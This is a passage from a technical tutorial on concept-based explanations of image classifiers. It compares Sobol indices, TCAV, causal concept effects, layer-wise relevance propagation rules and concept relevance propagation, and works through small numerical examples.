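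Sobol indices are based on variance, which is never negative, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. Suppose the logit is 1 + 6m − 3e, where e is the fraction that remains of "pointed ears", a concept that counts against St Bernards. Occlusion gives the muzzle a score of 6 and the ears −3, while their Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The indices are also shares of the total variance, so they don't show whether the changes moved the logit by ten points or by a hundredth of a point.

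Scores based on y = g(uVᵀ) also depend on how good the reconstruction is. If it omits something the network relies on, no concept's score will reflect it. Kůr and colleagues proved that the reconstruction error limits how much of the model's output the concepts can miss. They also showed when the concepts' contributions add up to the prediction, and how large the gap can be when they don't. These guarantees are most useful when the reconstruction error is small.

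### From one image to a whole class

Importance scores for a single image can explain why a network misclassified it. For example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Fel, Picard and colleagues found that the two most influential concepts were dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Fel and colleagues' figures for "lemon" come from two measures that turn such local scores into a description of a class. A concept's *prevalence* is the share of images in which it ranks first (90% for peel texture), and its *reliability* is the network's accuracy on those images (40% for piled round yellow objects). The other two concepts were a wedge shape and green objects hanging on a tree.

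So the network usually relies on the peel, and the pile is the concept to investigate, even though few images depend on it. Local scores also explained a false positive, in which the network labelled a cathedral roof as a lemon because the roof was wedge-shaped.

Both measures count only the top concept in each image, so a concept that always comes a close second has a prevalence of zero, however much it contributes. Reliability is also only a correlation. Piles of lemons may be hard to classify for some other reason, such as the small size of each fruit, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that relying on the pile caused the errors.

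### Concepts that accompany the real cause

Two properties that often occur together can be hard to separate inside a network. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that classifies animals only by colour, black or white. Cats and dogs are equally common in the data, but nine in ten cats are white and nine in ten dogs are black. The concept vector for "cat" may then lie close to the one for "white", and TCAV may wrongly indicate that the model uses species.

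For example, suppose the hidden layer has one unit for species (1 for cats, 0 for dogs) and one for whiteness (1 for white, 0 for black), and only whiteness affects the output. The average activations are (1, 0.9) for cats and (0, 0.1) for dogs. The difference between them, (1, 0.8), is the pattern-based CAV for "cat" before scaling. A step along it increases whiteness, so "cat" gets a TCAV score of 1 for the class "white". Removing this direction from the activations would also change whiteness.

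ConceptSHAP gives credit to species even if the model never uses it and the concept vectors separate the two properties perfectly. Someone who knows only the species can guess the colour correctly 90% of the time, so η is 0.8 for species alone and 1 for colour alone. Averaging over both orderings gives species a score of 0.4 and colour a score of 0.6.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) proposes changing the input itself. For a concept C that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect is

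CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

where I is an image and f is the classifier. The notation do(C = 1) means that we set the concept to "present" in the process that generates the image, instead of selecting images that happen to contain it. If we turn every white cat into a white dog and every black cat into a black dog, the output stays the same, so species has an effect of zero. The score is an average over images and keeps its sign, which means that opposite effects in different images can cancel out.

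Measuring the effect of changing a concept requires images that differ only in that concept. Researchers can get these images by working in a setting where they control the concept directly, or by training a generative model to produce images with chosen concept values.

The result also depends on why the properties occur together. If the correlation comes only from how someone collected the pictures, changing the species should not change the colour. But if being a cat made an animal more likely to be white, turning cats into dogs would also turn many of them black. The probability of the answer "white" would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and species would have an effect of 0.8 through its influence on colour.

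### Editing faces with a causal model

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, make such assumptions explicit. They combine the classifier with a causal model of how the concepts influence one another and a generator that edits images to match new concept values. Their score, the *probability of sufficiency*, is the probability that adding a concept to images that lack it and receive one prediction would change the prediction to another. They define the score for removing a concept in the same way.

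They tested this on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for features such as glasses and hair colour. For people whom a classifier had labelled young, giving them grey hair changed the prediction to "old" with a probability of 0.318, compared with 0.002 for adding glasses. For grey hair, the probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, a difference that an average over everyone would not show.

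Another classifier predicted the dataset's label "attractive". For young women without makeup whom it had labelled unattractive, adding makeup had a probability of sufficiency of 0.410. In the causal model, makeup also affects whether a nose looks pointed and whether eyebrows look arched. When the researchers treated the concepts as independent, this probability fell to 0.353.

The results for arched eyebrows differed sharply from TCAV's. For women without arched eyebrows whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, the concept's TCAV score for "attractive" was 0.995, but adding arched eyebrows had a probability of sufficiency of only 0.034. The definitions could explain part of this gap, because TCAV counts an increase of any size, while sufficiency requires the prediction to change. This difference can't explain the results for men who already had arched eyebrows. According to TCAV, a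 small step away from the concept would raise the "attractive" logit for only about 1% of them, yet editing the eyebrows changed the prediction to "attractive" with a probability of 0.214.

Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction reflects other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. This is plausible, but the edited images could also be responsible. The generator learned from ordinary photographs, so it may also change features other than the intended concept. The researchers acknowledge that the poorer quality of the images with grey hair may have contributed to one of their results. The causal model is also uncertain, since they relied partly on a language model to decide which concepts influence which.

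### Why a beagle and not a foxhound?

A concept can matter to a class without helping the network distinguish it from a similar one. Drooping ears, for example, might raise the logits for "beagle" and "English foxhound" almost equally. *Contrastive Concept Importance* therefore scores the margin between two logits:

M = logit for beagle − logit for foxhound

The method extracts concepts with NMF and applies integrated gradients to their amounts, using a baseline with no concepts. A positive score means that the concept favours the beagle over the foxhound. Because integrated gradients are additive, each score equals the concept's contribution to the beagle logit minus its contribution to the foxhound logit. If drooping ears contribute 4 to the beagle logit and 3.5 to the foxhound logit, they score only 0.5. A concept that contributes 1 and 3 scores −2 and so favours the foxhound, even though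 it is evidence for a beagle when we consider that class alone. Despite the name, these scores are contributions, because they add up to the reconstruction's margin minus the baseline's margin.

A test compared a ResNet-50's logits for "beagle" and "foxhound" using ten concepts from images that the network associated with beagles. One concept strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less to this comparison. Several concepts raised both logits, which may help explain why the network often confuses the two breeds. More concepts clearly favoured the beagle when the alternative was a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often.

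The researchers also changed the two highest-ranked concepts for each pair and compared the effect on the margin with the effect on broader distinctions, such as dogs against everything else. For beagles and foxhounds, the changes also affected the broader distinction, so these concepts are partly evidence for dogs in general. Across 12 target classes, the effect tended to become more specific to the pair as the alternative became less similar. In removal tests on 202 pairs, the contrastive ranking also identified concepts that affected the margin more than random concepts did.

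Because NMF loses information, the researchers advise caution about the exact size of the scores and trust their order and sign more. They also tried removing a concept from the original activations by subtracting the part that lies along its direction, which avoids the reconstruction. But when directions overlap, this also removes part of other concepts. In the earlier example, subtracting the grass direction from (5, 4, 7) leaves (−1, 4, 1). This removes 6 units of grass from an image that contained 5, because some of the muzzle lies along the same direction, and it produces a negative activation, which a ReLU never outputs.

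The choice of images also limits the explanation. The concepts in these tests came only from the target class, so a feature that appears in foxhounds but not in beagles might have no concept to represent it. The researchers propose a dictionary shared by all classes, perhaps from a sparse autoencoder, as a next step.

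## Relevance as a share of one prediction

The scores in the previous section mostly come from changing concepts and rerunning the rest of the network. For a layer of VGG-16 with 512 channels, occlusion needs 512 extra runs to explain one photograph, and Shapley values need far more. Achtibat and colleagues instead start from the prediction the network has already made, trace its logit back through the layers, and record how much of it passes through each channel. For a photograph labelled "dog", "fur" might account for 4 points of the logit and "eye" for 1.

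### Why trace a prediction back?

Their argument starts from the heat map, which adds up many flows of relevance, one through each channel, so a bright pixel doesn't show which channels made it bright. Researchers who produced heat maps by backward propagation already calculated the relevance of every hidden channel. They usually discarded these numbers, because a score for channel 274 means little to someone who doesn't know what that channel detects. If we can find out what the channels detect, we can use these numbers to explain the prediction.

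The method also needs only one backward pass to score every channel in every layer, and nobody has to collect example pictures, label data or retrain the network. Because it leaves the image and its activations unchanged, it avoids the unnatural states that can arise when we remove a concept.

One of their examples is a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 labelled "swimming trunks". Of the five most relevant channels in a late layer, three responded to his upper body, skin and hair, two to the water, and none to the trunks.

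### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The underlying method is *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. On the way forward, unit j in a layer computes

z_ij = a_i w_ij,  z_j = Σ_i z_ij,  a_j = σ(z_j)

where a_i is the activation of unit i in the layer below, w_ij is the weight between them and σ is the nonlinear function. So z_ij is the amount that unit i adds to the sum in unit j.

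On the way back, suppose we already know the relevance R_j of unit j. LRP divides it among the units below in proportion to what each one added:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

This is the *message* from j to i. A unit usually feeds several units above it, so we add up the messages it receives:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

We first set the relevance of the chosen class to its logit and the relevance of every other class to zero. We then repeat the two steps layer by layer. The nonlinear function passes relevance through unchanged.

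Since the z_ij add up to z_j, the fractions z_ij / z_j add up to 1, and no relevance appears or disappears between layers:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j Σ_i (z_ij / z_j) = Σ_j R_j

This is *conservation*, the form that completeness takes in relevance propagation. In real layers, most units also add a constant, the *bias*, to their sum. We can treat the bias as another input, but the relevance it receives never reaches the pixels, so the pixels' relevances may not add up exactly to the logit.

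A small example shows the whole calculation. Suppose a photograph of a St Bernard has only two regions, the head with a value of 2 and the body with a value of 1. The hidden layer has three channels:

- muzzle = 2 × head − body = 3
- coat = head + 2 × body = 4
- pointed ears = head − body = 1

The logit is 2 × muzzle + coat − 3 × pointed ears = 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. In the first backward step, the muzzle receives a relevance of (6/7) × 7 = 6, the coat 4 and the pointed ears −3.

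In the second step, each channel passes its relevance to the two regions. The head added 4 to the muzzle channel and the body added −1, for a sum of 3. The head therefore receives (4/3) × 6 = 8, and the body receives (−1/3) × 6 = −2. Doing the same for the other channels gives:

| Relevance from | To the head | To the body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Coat | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pointed ears | −6 | 3 | −3 |
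| All channels | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The pointed-ears channel counts against the St Bernard. The head receives −6 because it made that channel more active, and the body receives 3 because it made the channel less active. An ordinary heat map shows only the bottom row.

### Stabilising and sign-weighting rules

The rule above is known as LRP-0. It becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs add 10 and −9.9 to a unit, their sum is 0.1, and LRP-0 passes on 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. The *ε rule* limits this by adding a small number ε, with the same sign as z_j, to the denominator:

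R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j ± ε) × R_j

With ε = 0.1, the multiples in the example shrink to 50 and −49.5. They add up to 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance disappears. Units whose sums are far from zero lose very little relevance when ε is small.

Other rules treat positive and negative terms separately. Writing z_ij⁺ for the positive terms and z_ij⁻ for the negative ones, the *αβ rule* is

R_i←j = (α z_ij⁺ / Σ_i z_ij⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_i z_ij⁻) R_j,  with α − β = 1

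The condition on α and β keeps total relevance the same. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the *z⁺ rule*, which assigns relevance only to inputs that made the unit more active. The *γ rule* lies between LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule because it increases positive weights by a fixed proportion before calculating the shares.

These choices matter even in the small example. Here is the relevance of the three channels under three rules:

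| Rule | Muzzle | Coat | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8.4 | 5.6 | −7 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (z⁺) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 7.

In practice, analysts use different rules for different layers. The last few layers combine evidence for and against each class, and a rule that ignored negative terms there would lose much of what separates one class from another, so LRP-0 or the ε rule suits these layers. Relevance then passes back through many convolutional layers, where positive and negative terms often nearly cancel and LRP-0 produces noisy maps, so analysts tend to use the αβ or γ rule there. Achtibat and colleagues use such mixtures, citing earlier work in which the mixtures improved explanations.

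### Following one concept through the network

*Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP) adds a mask to the LRP message:

R_i←j(x | θ) = (z_ij / z_j) × m_j × R_j(x | θ)

Here θ is the set of conditions, namely the class we want to explain and the concepts we want to follow. The mask m_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. In layers where we set no condition, every m_j is 1. LRP already does something similar at the output, where it keeps the logit of one class and sets the others to zero. CRP extends this to hidden layers.

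If we choose two channels in the same layer, relevance can pass through either one, but if they are in different layers, only relevance that passes through both reaches the input. In a convolutional layer, the mask applies to a channel at every position in the image.

To score the concept, we add up the relevance that arrives at the input:

R(x | θ) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

In the St Bernard example, following the muzzle channel back to the input gives 8 for the head and −2 for the body (the first row of the earlier table), for a score of 6. The rule conserves relevance, so this equals the channel's relevance at the concept's layer, and someone who wants only the score can stop there. Continuing to the input also shows where the relevance comes from, which lets us restrict the sum to a region. Within the head, the muzzle scores 8, the coat 2 and the pointed ears −6.

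The brightest part of a heat map may not belong to the concept with the highest total relevance. In one photograph of a dog, the ordinary heat map was brightest around the eye, but CRP gave "fur" a higher total than "eye". The relevance of "eye" was concentrated in a few pixels, which made them bright, while that of "fur" was spread thinly over the whole animal. Some of the relevance of the "snout" channel also fell on the pixels around the eye.

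### What a concept is made of

The relevance passed between two hidden layers shows how the network builds one concept from simpler ones. We choose a channel, follow its relevance back one layer, and add up the relevance that each lower channel receives across all positions in the image. Repeating this for the lower channels produces a *concept composition graph*, in which the thickness of each connection shows its share of the relevance.

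Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. They started from channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16. They named this channel "animal on branch" after looking at the images in which it was most relevant. In the two convolutional layers before it, the most relevant channels fell into two groups, one for the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and one for the plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). So for this photograph, the network seems to assemble "animal on branch" from an animal-like texture and a horizontal structure.

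Earlier methods drew similar graphs from the network's weights or average activations, so each graph covered a whole model or class. CRP draws a graph for each photograph, so if another photograph activates channel 102 through fur instead of feathers, its graph will show that.

At any one position, the division of relevance among lower channels depends only on z_ij / z_j, which is the same for every class. The class we explain affects the graph only through how much relevance the channel has at each position. The graph therefore mostly describes how the photograph activated "animal on branch", and the relevance of the channel itself shows how much that activation mattered for "bee-eater". The graph includes only the two strongest connections at each step.

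### From single predictions to class prototypes

A relevance score describes one photograph and can be hard to judge on its own. If "water" is highly relevant to a prediction of "flamingo", the score doesn't show whether that is normal for the network. To find out, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) compares each prediction with typical predictions of the same class.

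For every training image of a class, they collect the relevance of each channel in a layer into a vector ν. They then fit a *Gaussian mixture* to these vectors, which describes them as several clusters:

p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ_i and covariance matrix Σ_i, which describes how the relevances vary together. The weight λ_i is the share of images in the cluster. Each centre is a *prototype*, a typical way for the network to arrive at the class. The researchers illustrate each prototype with the training image closest to it.

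For a new prediction, the difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. Suppose the flamingo prototype has relevances of 3 for feathers, 3 for red and 2 for water, and a new photograph has 3, 1 and 4. The differences are 0, −2 and +2, so the network relied less on red and more on water than usual. Dreyer and colleagues found this pattern in a real photograph of a pale flamingo surrounded by water. The prediction was still fairly ordinary, because one of the class's prototypes consisted of flamingos standing in water.

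Averaging relevance over a class would mix such groups. Keeping them apart also exposed problems in ImageNet. One prototype for "tiger cat" contained tigers, and one for "passenger car" contained buses, apparently because people had confused similar names when labelling the pictures. For "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey watermark in Chinese characters. A separate cluster contained cats sitting in cartons, and in these pictures the cat's features raised the network's confidence in "carton".

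This comparison shows what is usual for the network, which may differ from what is right. A prediction of "carton" that relies on the watermark would count as typical. Similarly, many training images for "Windsor tie" had low resolution, so the network associated blur with the class, and a blurred photograph from an unrelated dataset passed as an ordinary tie. A person therefore still has to inspect the prototypes.

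Estimating the clusters also takes a lot of data. A full covariance matrix for 512 channels has more than 130,000 distinct entries, while ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images. More prototypes describe a class in finer detail but vary more from one subset of the data to another.

### Relevance for directions and subspaces

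All these examples treat a channel as a concept. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, extend relevance to concepts that spread over many channels. They insert a "virtual layer" that rewrites the activations in terms of concepts and then converts them back:

a′ = Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ a = a

The columns of U_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace of concept k. The subspaces are perpendicular to one another and together fill the whole activation space, so the layer changes nothing about the network's output. But it creates an intermediate step, h_k = U_kᵀ a, at which each concept has its own units. Applying LRP-0 to this step gives

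R_k = Σ_j [h_kᵀ (U_k)_j / a_j] R_j = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c),  where c_j = R_j / a_j

Here (U_k)_j is row j of U_k, and the sum covers only active units. The vector c contains each active unit's relevance divided by its activation, and zeros for inactive units.

If the concept is a single direction u, the formula becomes R = (u · a)(u · c). For example, a layer with activations (3, 1) and relevances (6, 1) has c = (2, 1). The direction (0.8, 0.6) then has a relevance of 3 × 2.2 = 6.6, and the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) has −1 × −0.4 = 0.4. These add up to 7, the layer's total relevance.

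In a ReLU network, LRP-0 makes c equal to the gradient of the logit at every active unit. Relevance is then the product of two quantities from the first section, the amount of the concept and the sensitivity that TCAV measures, apart from the effect of inactive units on the sensitivity. In the first St Bernard example, the relevance is 2 × 3 = 6 for the muzzle and 5 × 0 = 0 for the grass. This interpretation doesn't hold for other LRP rules, because c is then no longer the gradient.

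Chormai and colleagues also use the formula to find concepts. Their *principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) computes the subspace with the highest average relevance over a class, which is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the matrix E[acᵀ + caᵀ]. PRCA would therefore leave out the grass, which PCA would readily find.

A second method, *disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA), divides the layer into several subspaces. It favours subspaces that have very high relevance for some images, and balances relevance among them so that one doesn't get all of it. No formula gives the solution directly, so the method starts from random subspaces and improves them step by step. For "basketball" in VGG-16, the four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

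The researchers tested PRCA by removing patches from images, starting with those it rated most relevant, and measuring how quickly the output fell. Lower scores are better. On one VGG-16, PRCA's single most relevant direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.67 for the most relevant channel, 7.92 for the first PCA direction and 9.28 for a random direction. PRCA beat these three alternatives in all six combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. On this VGG-16, it also beat a heat map that used the whole layer (5.97), perhaps because PRCA leaves out weak evidence against the class. In four of the other five combinations, the whole layer did slightly better.

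DRSA matched or outperformed its alternatives in a similar test. But that test removes the most relevant patches for all four concepts at once, so concepts score better if they appear in different places. Separating the colour of an eye from its shape might not improve the score, because both appear in the same place. The analyst chooses the number of subspaces, which must be perpendicular, like the directions in PCA. This doesn't suit concepts that overlap in the layer.

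### How much depends on the rule

Conservation restricts only the sum of the scores, so any three numbers that add up to 7 would conserve the St Bernard logit. The three rules in the earlier table gave the pointed ears scores of −3, −7 and 0. A person who asks whether the network saw evidence against a St Bernard would therefore be told that it saw some, a lot or none, depending on the rule.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on their prototypes. They built prototypes for 20 ImageNet classes with different ways of scoring the channels. These are some of the results for VGG-16, averaged over layers, with higher numbers being better:

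| Channel scores | Removal test | Stability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule | 12.2 | 91.7 | 56.4 |
| Gradient × activation | 12.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 |
| LRP, mixed rules | 12.6 | 98.1 | 42.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.0 | 98.7 | 43.6 |
| Mean activation | 11.1 | 98.7 | 24.8 |

The removal test sets the most relevant concepts to zero and measures the fall in the logit. Stability is the similarity between prototypes from different subsets of the data. Coverage measures how well the prototypes match new images to the correct class among eight similar ones, such as different kinds of cats. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that discards negative values at every layer.

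The best rule depends on the purpose. Changing the rule hardly affected the removal test, but the ε rule separated similar classes much better than the mixture did, while the mixture produced more stable prototypes. Dreyer and colleagues chose the ε rule, although mixtures are usually recommended for heat maps.

The first two rows are almost identical because LRP-0 gives the same scores as multiplying each activation by its gradient in a network made only of linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, and a small ε changes those scores little. EfficientNet uses a different nonlinear function, and the two methods had coverage scores of 71.3 and 50.8 on it.

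A defender of LRP can reply that every contribution involves a choice, such as the baseline in integrated gradients, and that tests can narrow the options. This is fair as long as analysts report the rule they used. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to unstated choices, including modified backward rules. But tests can't settle which rule to use when different tests support different rules, as they do here. A relevance of −3 for pointed ears therefore depends on both the network and LRP-0. It is safer to rely on findings that hold under several reasonable rules, such as the muzzle ranking above the coat in all three rows of the earlier table.

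### Rules that ignore the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) raises a more serious objection to some rules, arguing that heat maps from the z⁺ rule and several other modified backward passes hardly depend on the network's last layers. Those layers determine which class the network predicts, so a heat map that hardly depends on them can't explain the prediction.

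The cause is that the z⁺ rule passes on only positive shares. Suppose each layer has two units. The first upper unit sends 80% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 20% to the second, while the second upper unit sends 40% and 60%. If all the relevance for "cat" starts in the first unit and all the relevance for "dog" starts in the second, then, as percentages, the two develop like this:

| Layers crossed | Cat | Dog |
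|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 |
| 1 | 80, 20 | 40, 60 |
| 2 | 72, 28 | 56, 44 |
| 3 | 68.8, 31.2 | 62.4, 37.6 |

The gap shrinks by 60% at every layer, and after ten layers both distributions are practically 67 and 33. Relevance is still conserved at every layer, but the result no longer depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the starting vector can change the strength of the map but not its pattern.

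They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. For a picture with a Persian cat and a spaniel, the z⁺ rule produced almost the same heat map whichever animal they asked about. Maps for the correct class and for a random class were nearly identical. Replacing the learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, changed the network's output but barely changed the maps. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still lost most of the information about the class. Larger values of α and β preserved more of it on VGG-16, but the maps became noisy.

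LRP-0 passed the tests. In these networks, it multiplies the input by the gradient, which depends on every layer. But analysts face a trade-off, because LRP-0's noise was their reason for modifying the backward pass.

One response is to mix rules, which other researchers had reported made heat maps more specific to the class. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture with LRP-0 in the final dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomising the weights did change the maps, but mainly by making whole areas of the image brighter or dimmer rather than highlighting different details within them. On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't solve the problem. Subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class also makes the differences easier to see, but Sixt and colleagues argue that it doesn't fix the cause.

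*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues in response that the maps show the input information the network used in its decision, and that people were wrong to treat them as scores for the inputs. This interpretation may explain why the maps look so clear, but it gives up the claim that matters here, that each number is a share of the logit.

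Concept relevance has a better defence, because a late channel's score doesn't depend on how relevance is propagated through the layers closer to the input. In VGG-16, relevance crosses only three dense layers before it reaches the last convolutional layer. If those dense layers use LRP-0, the scores of that convolutional layer's channels depend on all the later weights. The reversed signs for "laptop computer" and "remote control" in the first section are consistent with this. The defence is weaker for channels in earlier layers, and for scores that use the z⁺ rule all the way from the output.

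Conditional heat maps are more vulnerable because relevance must still pass through all the convolutional layers to reach the pixels, so two channels that detect different things at the same place could produce similar maps. This is an inference from the results of Sixt and colleagues, who didn't test conditional maps. Analysts can check their own set-up by comparing the maps for two such channels. To check the concept scores, they can explain a second class or randomise the last layer. If the relative scores of the concepts stay the same, the scores do not explain the prediction.

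## When the scores agree and when they differ

The scores described so far can rank the same concepts differently for the same prediction. One of the scores may be wrong, or they may measure different things. We can find out which by working through two examples with invented numbers, using networks small enough to check by hand.

### Four concepts in a weighted sum

Suppose the last hidden layer represents four concepts. A photograph of a dog beside a pond gives activations of 6 for fur, 1 for eye, 3 for grass and 1 for water. The "dog" logit is a weighted sum with weights 1, 4, 0 and −2 and no bias:

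y = 1 × 6 + 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 8

| Score | Fur | Eye | Grass | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Contribution | 6 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.07 |
| TCAV | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The *gradient* of each concept is its weight, so eye ranks first. This score is suited to finding which small change to the layer would raise the logit fastest.

The *contribution* is the weight multiplied by the activation, so fur ranks first. It measures how many of the 8 points came from each concept. Occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and LRP-0 all produce this row.

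*Total Sobol indices* are computed by fading the concepts by random amounts. In a weighted sum, they are proportional to the squares of the contributions (36, 16, 0 and 4, out of 56). Squaring removes the minus sign, so water, which is evidence against a dog, looks like weak evidence for one.

*TCAV* can give only a score of 0 or 1 in this layer. Grass has no effect on the logit and water lowers it, but both score 0.

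These numbers are consistent with one another. The activations and the weights are enough to calculate every row, although neither the Sobol indices nor the TCAV scores contain enough information to recover the weights.

Unlike the contributions, the gradient ranking depends on the units we use for each concept. If we measured "eye" on a scale four times finer, its activation would be 4 and its weight 1. The network and the contribution of 4 would stay the same, but eye would tie with fur in the gradient ranking. Extraction methods often don't fix this scale, because we can double a concept's direction and halve its activations without changing the reconstruction. TCAV avoids the problem by giving every vector a length of 1.

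### Two concepts and a ceiling

In the second example, the output for "zebra" rises with the evidence until it reaches a ceiling:

y = min(1, u₁ + u₂)

Here u₁ is the amount of stripes and u₂ the amount of mane. Both are 1, so the photograph contains twice as much evidence as the network needs. The two concepts play identical roles and always get the same score, but that score depends on the method:

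| Method | Score of each concept | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | Would slightly more of it change the output? |
| Occlusion | 0 | Would removing it alone change the output? |
| LRP-0 | 0 | How much of the output does the rule pass back to it? |
| Insertion | 1 | How much does it add when nothing else is present? |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | How much does it add on average, over all orders of adding the concepts? |
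| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | How much does it add as all the concepts grow together from zero? |
| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | How much of the output's variation involves it, if we fade the concepts at random? |

LRP-0 gives each concept a relevance of 0, which is the least obvious of the results. To apply the rule, we need a network that computes y, such as ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s = u₁ + u₂. With s = 2, the two hidden units have activations of 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. In the backward pass, the first unit receives a relevance of 2 and passes 1 to each concept. The second unit receives −1. Its sum was 1 + 1 − 1, where the last term is its bias, so it passes −1 to each concept and +1 to the bias. Each concept ends up with 1 − 1 = 0, and relevance is conserved because the bias receives the whole output.

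Other propagation rules give different scores. The z⁺ rule leaves out the negative term at the output and gives each concept 0.5. But it gives both concepts 0 in the network 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which has the same output as the first network for any amounts of stripes and mane. The z⁺ scores therefore depend on how the network is wired as well as on what it computes. The other scores in the table would be the same for both networks.

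So the methods' results are consistent, but people may draw conflicting conclusions from them. Someone who sees an occlusion score of 0 might say that the network ignores stripes, which is false because removing both concepts lowers the output from 1 to 0. Someone who sees an insertion score of 1 might say that the network needs stripes, which is also false.

Insertion and occlusion scores are more informative together than either is alone. A concept that scores 1 on insertion and 0 on occlusion is sufficient but replaceable. If the output were instead u₁ × u₂, so that the network needed both concepts, each would score 0 on insertion and 1 on occlusion. Shapley values are 0.5 in both cases, so they can't distinguish a network that needs only one of the concepts from a network that needs both.

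### What the optimality theorems prove

The scores differ in the second example because of the ceiling. In the last hidden layer, a class logit is usually a weighted sum, as in the first example. Fel and colleagues showed that the plain gradient for each concept is then its weight. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the concept amounts, also gives the weight. VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, gives every concept 0 because the gradient never changes.

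Occlusion, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the concept amount all rank concepts by their contribution. The paper's derivation gives integrated gradients half the contribution. The correct value is the full contribution, because integrated gradients must add up to the output, but this doesn't change the ranking. RISE averages the output over random masks that leave the concept in place, which gives half the contribution plus a constant that is the same for every concept.

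Fel and colleagues proved that these last four scores are optimal on three tests in this layer. The first test removes concepts in order of their score and records how fast the output falls. The second adds them in the same order and records how fast the output rises. The third removes random sets of concepts and correlates the fall in the output with the total score of each set.

The proof relies on the fact that contributions in a weighted sum add up. For any number of concepts removed, removing those with the largest contributions therefore lowers the logit the most. In the dog example, removing the concepts in order of contribution takes the logit from 8 to 2, −2, −2 and 0. The gradient ranking starts with eye and gives 4, −2, −2 and 0, while the Sobol ranking removes water before grass and gives 2, −2, 0 and 0. At every step, the logit under the contribution ranking is at least as low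 as under the other two.

Scores can be optimal under the theorems without showing whether a concept helps, hurts or has no effect, because the removal and insertion tests depend only on the order of the concepts, and the correlation test ignores any constant added to every score. For example, RISE gives fur 7, eye 6, grass 4 and water 3. These scores are optimal on all three tests, although grass has no effect and water counts against the dog.

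The tests also favour contributions by design, because a contribution measures the effect of removing a concept completely. The gradient is still the better measure for small changes. Fel and colleagues stress that the result holds only in the last hidden layer, because the proof relies on a weighted sum.

### When the contributions add up

Kůr and colleagues (September 2026) studied the size of the scores rather than their order. They consider an extraction method as an encoder, which turns activations into concept amounts v, and a decoder D, which turns those amounts back into activations. The function γ = g∘D then maps the amounts to the output. They compare three rules, with b = γ(0) as the baseline:

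- Insertion: γ(concept i alone) − b
- Occlusion: γ(v) − γ(v without concept i)
- Gradient-times-input: vᵢ × ∂γ/∂vᵢ

If γ is *affine* (a weighted sum plus a constant), all three rules give concept i the same score, aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the concept's weight. The terms for the other concepts cancel in the subtractions. The scores and the baseline then add up exactly to γ(v).

This holds even if the encoder is nonlinear, so it applies to NMF and to sparse autoencoders with a linear decoder, provided g is affine too. It doesn't generally apply to probabilities, because converting logits into probabilities is not affine.

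However, γ(v) is the output for the *reconstructed* activations, which may differ from the network's real output. Kůr and colleagues therefore split the error into two parts:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The *attribution error* is the difference between the network's output and the sum of the baseline and the scores. The *fidelity error* is the difference between the network's output and the output for the reconstruction. The *additivity error* is the difference between the output for the reconstruction and the sum of the baseline and the scores. Each error is computed as the root mean square of its difference over many images.

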